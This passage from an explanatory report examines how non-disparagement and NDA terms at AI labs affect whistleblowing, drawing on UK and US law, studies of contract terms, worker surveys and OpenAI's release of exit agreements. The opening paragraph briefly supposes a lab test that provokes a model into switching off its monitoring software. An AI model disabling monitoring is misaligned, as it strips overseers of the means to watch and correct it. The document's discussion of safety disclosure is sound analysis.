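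The two countries differ most on statement (b). If the lab designed its test to provoke the model into switching off the monitoring software, and nobody was at risk, the result would probably not show a danger to anyone's health or safety. If the lab was about to release the model with the same fault, and managers had ignored her warning, she would have a good case for telling a newspaper. Her case would be stronger if she left out details that could help someone repeat the attack.

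For statement (c), American law gives less protection than British law to someone who reports a danger that breaks no law, but a British researcher has to be more careful about whom she tells. If she reported a dangerous release to the AI Security Institute and it was not on the government's list of prescribed persons, she would have to meet the stricter conditions that apply to telling a newspaper. A judge would still be reluctant to punish her for telling a government body about a threat to the public.

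Statement (d) shows no crime or danger, so section 43J would not normally protect it. The former employee might argue that the secrecy was part of a deliberate attempt to hide a danger, but she would have to say what the danger was. An American employee could usually rely on labour law instead. In practice the lab would struggle to show that it had lost anything.

She would have a better chance than Wynn-Williams of getting a judge's decision. Section 203 of the 1996 Act prevents an employer from using an ordinary contract to keep a worker out of an employment tribunal, so an arbitration clause could not block a whistleblowing claim. The lab might still take its own claim for breach of contract to an arbitrator.

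## Whether unenforceable terms still keep people silent

A former researcher who would probably win in court may still decide not to speak, because she may not know that she would win and finding out costs money. Lawyers call this the *in terrorem* effect of a contract term, from the Latin for "by way of threat".

Suppose the researcher with $1.5 million of vested units is considering telling an interviewer that her old lab is reckless. She puts the chance that the lab will act against her at 5 per cent. If it does, she will pay $200,000 in legal fees and, by her lawyer's estimate, have a 10 per cent chance of losing her units, for an average loss of $350,000. The interview therefore has an expected cost of $17,500. Even if her lawyer were certain that the term was void, she would still have to pay the fees, and the expected cost would fall only to $10,000. She earns nothing from the interview,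 and most of the benefit goes to other people.

### What workers believe about their contracts

The best evidence on workers' beliefs concerns non-compete clauses, which some American states, including California, refuse to enforce against employees. In a survey of about 11,500 American workers, Prescott and Starr (2024) found that people tend to think even clearly unenforceable clauses bind them. Those who believed this thought their employer was more likely to sue them if they joined a competitor, and the belief probably led some of them to pass up better jobs. Prescott and Starr then ran an experiment in which they told workers whether their clauses were enforceable. This changed workers' beliefs and plans, but unenforceable clauses still affected some decisions about taking a new job.

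AI researchers can afford better legal advice than most of those workers. But although a Californian lawyer can confidently say that a non-compete clause is void, the lawyer cannot say the same about a promise never to criticise a former employer.

A person may also forget a term until something brings it to mind. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) describes the case of Pariss Athena, a former intern at a large technology company who talked on a podcast about the racism she experienced there. Almost as soon as the episode came out, she asked the host to take it down because she had remembered her NDA.

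Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr studied a similar effect in *Clause and Effect*, a field experiment with two finance firms. They made about 14,000 offers of short-term work to freelance recruiters, and randomly varied the pay, whether the contract had a non-compete clause and how prominent the clause was. Without the clause, workers were 36 to 52 per cent more likely to move between the competing firms. Many seemed unaware of the clause until the firm contacted them after the job ended. Google DeepMind's British staff likewise discovered their lifetime ban only when Sofia Liguori's interview prompted them to check. A company can therefore make an old clause effective by sending a departing employee a single letter.

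The experiment is also relevant to the labs' worry about leaks. Every contract included a non-disclosure agreement, and removing the non-compete clause caused no detectable loss of secrets. However, the firms' secrets were probably less valuable than an AI lab's training methods.

### Employer reviews after three states limited NDAs

The largest study of speech itself relies on state laws that stopped employers from using contracts to hide unlawful conduct at work. The laws took effect in California and New Jersey in 2019 and in Illinois in 2020, though New Jersey's covered only discrimination, retaliation and harassment. Sockin and colleagues examined about 3.65 million reviews that current and former employees posted between January 2015 and June 2021 on Glassdoor, where people rate their employers from one to five stars. They used "NDA" to include non-disparagement terms.

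The researchers could not see which reviewers had signed an NDA, so they estimated how common NDAs were in each industry from a 2017 survey of 33,000 workers. About 70 per cent of workers in finance had signed one, compared with 41 per cent in construction. They then compared the change in ratings after each law between industries with many NDAs and industries with few, and subtracted the same difference in states without such a law. This removes trends that affected finance in every state and the effects of other new state laws that applied to all industries equally.

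Ratings fell by about 0.16 stars, or 4.7 per cent, in an industry with average use of NDAs. The estimate implies a fall about 0.08 stars larger in finance than in construction. One-star reviews became 16 per cent more common. Reviewers wrote 8 per cent more about the drawbacks of their workplace but no more about its advantages, and mentions of harassment and bullying rose by 22 per cent. In an updated version published in 2026, the researchers estimated the fall in ratings at about 6 per cent, mostly among firms that already had low ratings, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026).

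Sockin and colleagues have good reason to think that people were saying more, rather than that workplaces had got worse at the same time. Reviewers became about 20 per cent less likely to hide details such as their job title, as one would expect if they feared retaliation less. A change to Glassdoor's review form shortly before California's law took effect also made it harder for some users to hide their job title, but it affected all states and industries similarly, so the comparison should remove its effect.

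The laws may not account for the whole effect. News coverage of NDAs peaked around the time the laws passed, and Sockin and colleagues attribute 20 to 30 per cent of the change in ratings and concealment to that coverage. Reviewers also gave lower marks for career opportunities and senior management, although the laws protected only statements about unlawful conduct. Some people therefore seem to have responded to a general sense that speaking had become safer.

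The study measured the effect of a change in the law, so it does not isolate terms that courts would already have refused to enforce. Glassdoor reviewers are anonymous and run much less risk than a former researcher who gives an interview under her own name. NDAs should matter less to them, but the laws still changed what they wrote. Their anonymity isn't complete, since more than 100 employers have sued Glassdoor to identify reviewers, mostly without success.

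### What AI lab staff fear

There is much less evidence on AI staff. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan, a marketing agency, in which 82 per cent of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42 per cent mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40 per cent fear of losing equity or vesting. The respondents worked in AI generally, not necessarily at the leading labs, and were describing meetings with colleagues. The survey is therefore weak evidence of what a former employee would tell a newspaper, though the same two fears could apply.

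In a more relevant survey, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and Coventry University asked staff at six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, what stops them from speaking up. AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to be public.

Former employees can fear for their next job even when no contract binds them. There are few leading labs, and safety researchers at universities and non-profits often depend on them for access to models. Beth Barnes of METR thought that labs' informal power did more than non-disparagement terms to discourage criticism. She wrote that a lab might become less keen to collaborate with a critic, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still worked there. Liguori told the BBC that people were "scared of retaliation and putting their career at risk", according to IBTimes UK.

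A company can use these fears without suing anyone. Sockin and colleagues quote an employment lawyer who advises companies to send a critical reviewer a "strong letter" reminding them of the agreement, because they may then take the review down. One AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign among the company's employees for internal whistleblowing channels, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. A Google DeepMind employee who doubted that the lifetime clause was enforceable concluded that "the reason is to basically intimidate people".

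### Public statements of being free to speak

OpenAI's exit agreement forbade signers to mention it, so outsiders could not tell from a former employee's silence whether they had signed. Soon after OpenAI began releasing people from the agreement in May 2024, an online post, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, proposed that anyone free of it say so publicly. The silence of the rest would then suggest that they were still bound.

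The idea comes from the warrant canary. American companies that receive a secret government demand for customers' data often cannot legally reveal it. Some therefore publish a statement that they have never received one, and delete the statement if they do.

The post listed more than 500 people who might have signed OpenAI's agreement. Only five had said publicly that OpenAI had released them. The list included people who worked on AI safety for the American and British governments, and the post argued that nobody could trust them to judge OpenAI while they had a legal duty not to criticise it.

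But five statements could mean that OpenAI released ten people and half of them said so, or that it released 450 and about one in 90 did. Silence is informative only if most released people announce their release. Suppose OpenAI had released 450 of the 500. If 80 per cent of those people announced it, 90 would remain silent alongside the 50 who were still bound, and a silent person would have a 36 per cent chance of being bound. If only 5 per cent announced it, the chance would be about 10 per cent, almost the same as before anyone spoke.

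Former staff gave several reasons for not taking part. One who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 received an email lifting the non-disparagement term, but noticed that the promise to keep the agreement secret still applied, so announcing the release would have revealed the agreement. The person felt free to mention the matter only after asking for and receiving the company's permission. Some emails stated that OpenAI did not intend to enforce the agreement, while others lifted only the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. Barnes pointed out that her agreement could be changed only by a document that both sides signed, so she was unsure what effect an email from the company had.

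Jacob Hilton, another former employee, offered more ordinary explanations for the silence. He said most people don't want to attach their names to a controversy, and many didn't want to criticise OpenAI anyway. He also doubted that people in government jobs had felt very constrained, because they already had reasons to avoid attacking individual companies. The post's defenders replied that outsiders could never check this, since someone holding back would look the same as someone with nothing to say.

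Kelsey Piper, the journalist who exposed the agreements, was confident that OpenAI had released people widely. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the release all later told her that it covered them, and she saw no reason why the company would have singled them out. Apart from people with mutual agreements, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received a release email. People who left earlier did not always get one, but could get a release by asking. Her evidence is much better than a count of public statements because she asked people directly and they could answer in confidence.

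The exception still matters. Piper said that it covered Ilya Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic, several of whom had come from OpenAI. These people could not take part in the proposal honestly, and only someone who already knew about the mutual terms could learn anything from their silence.

A future employer could also defeat the method with a contract that requires former employees to deny having signed anything, though a judge could well refuse to enforce that promise. Warrant canaries work partly because the American government has limited power to make people lie.

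### People who spoke anyway

Terms like these do not silence everyone. Liguori and Andreas Kirsch criticised Google while their lifetime clauses were in force, before the company had promised not to use them. At OpenAI, Hilton thought some signers might never have noticed the non-disparagement clause.

Others speak anonymously. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* selected 30 anonymous disclosures made between March 2025 and February 2026, of which 16 concerned AI safety. AIWI had documented fewer named cases than that in nearly a decade. These disclosures show that secrecy terms do not stop information from getting out, but they also suggest that insiders think it is dangerous to identify themselves. Anonymity also prevents readers from judging what the source was in a position to know.

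Whistleblowers who give their names do not always fare badly. AIWI followed the careers of six in AI and technology. Three founded organisations that work on holding AI companies to account, one still works for the company they spoke out about, and another won a legal case but cannot find work. AIWI chose these six because they had become known, so the cases do not show how many others decided not to speak out.

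The apparent absence of lawsuits by labs over criticism is weak evidence that these terms don't silence people, since few people may have tested them. People who speak despite such a term tend to feel strongly. Liguori, for example, had resigned in protest. Someone who merely thinks her old lab's safety testing was careless has less reason to accept a small risk of a ruinous lawsuit, so the terms probably suppress moderate criticism more than outrage.

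### Ways of withdrawing a term

A lab that no longer wants to enforce a term can promise not to, release people individually or change the contract. Legislators can also ban the term. The remedies leave different people in doubt:

| Remedy | Who can rely on it | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public promise not to enforce | People the promise describes, if they hear of it | Whether the company can withdraw it, and which statements it covers |
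| Signed individual release | The person it names | Whether secrecy and equity conditions survive, and whether other people received one |
| Amended contract | Current staff who sign the new version | The position of people who have already left |
| Statutory ban | Everyone within the statute | Whether a particular statement or an older contract falls within it |

A public promise is quick and can cover thousands of people at once. It works best for a former employee who wants to speak now. It protects a Google DeepMind researcher less if she leaves in five years, when the company may have new managers who view the promise differently. An amended contract would protect her better, but it would not help Liguori or Kirsch, who would need their own releases.

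A complete release gives a former employee the most certainty. OpenAI's emails did not mention the promise of secrecy, which left some people unsure. A better release would let the person disclose both the agreement and the release, confirm that criticism will not affect their equity or their chance to sell it, and follow any procedure the agreement sets for changes. People could then say publicly that they had been released without asking permission. The company would still have to find everyone who had signed, including people who left years ago.

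A statute does not depend on the company's goodwill, and it can stop labs from asking for the promise at all. But who benefits depends on the details. California's 2019 law applied to existing agreements, while the Illinois and New Jersey laws applied only to new ones. Illinois also exempted terms for which the worker had received something in return. An Illinois worker who had signed a broad NDA in 2018 gained no new right from the law, though the publicity might have made her feel freer to speak.

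These laws have had effects beyond speech. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that after states limited NDAs, workplace safety and other conditions improved and employers filled vacancies faster. *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market* (Chen, Ma and Zhang, 2026) found that start-ups covered by such laws hired fewer women and raised less venture capital, though they also promoted more women. Chen and colleagues think the companies saw a greater legal risk. A law about criticism of AI labs would give the labs no obvious reason to hire fewer women, but they might respond in other ways legislators did not intend, such as sharing safety results with fewer staff.
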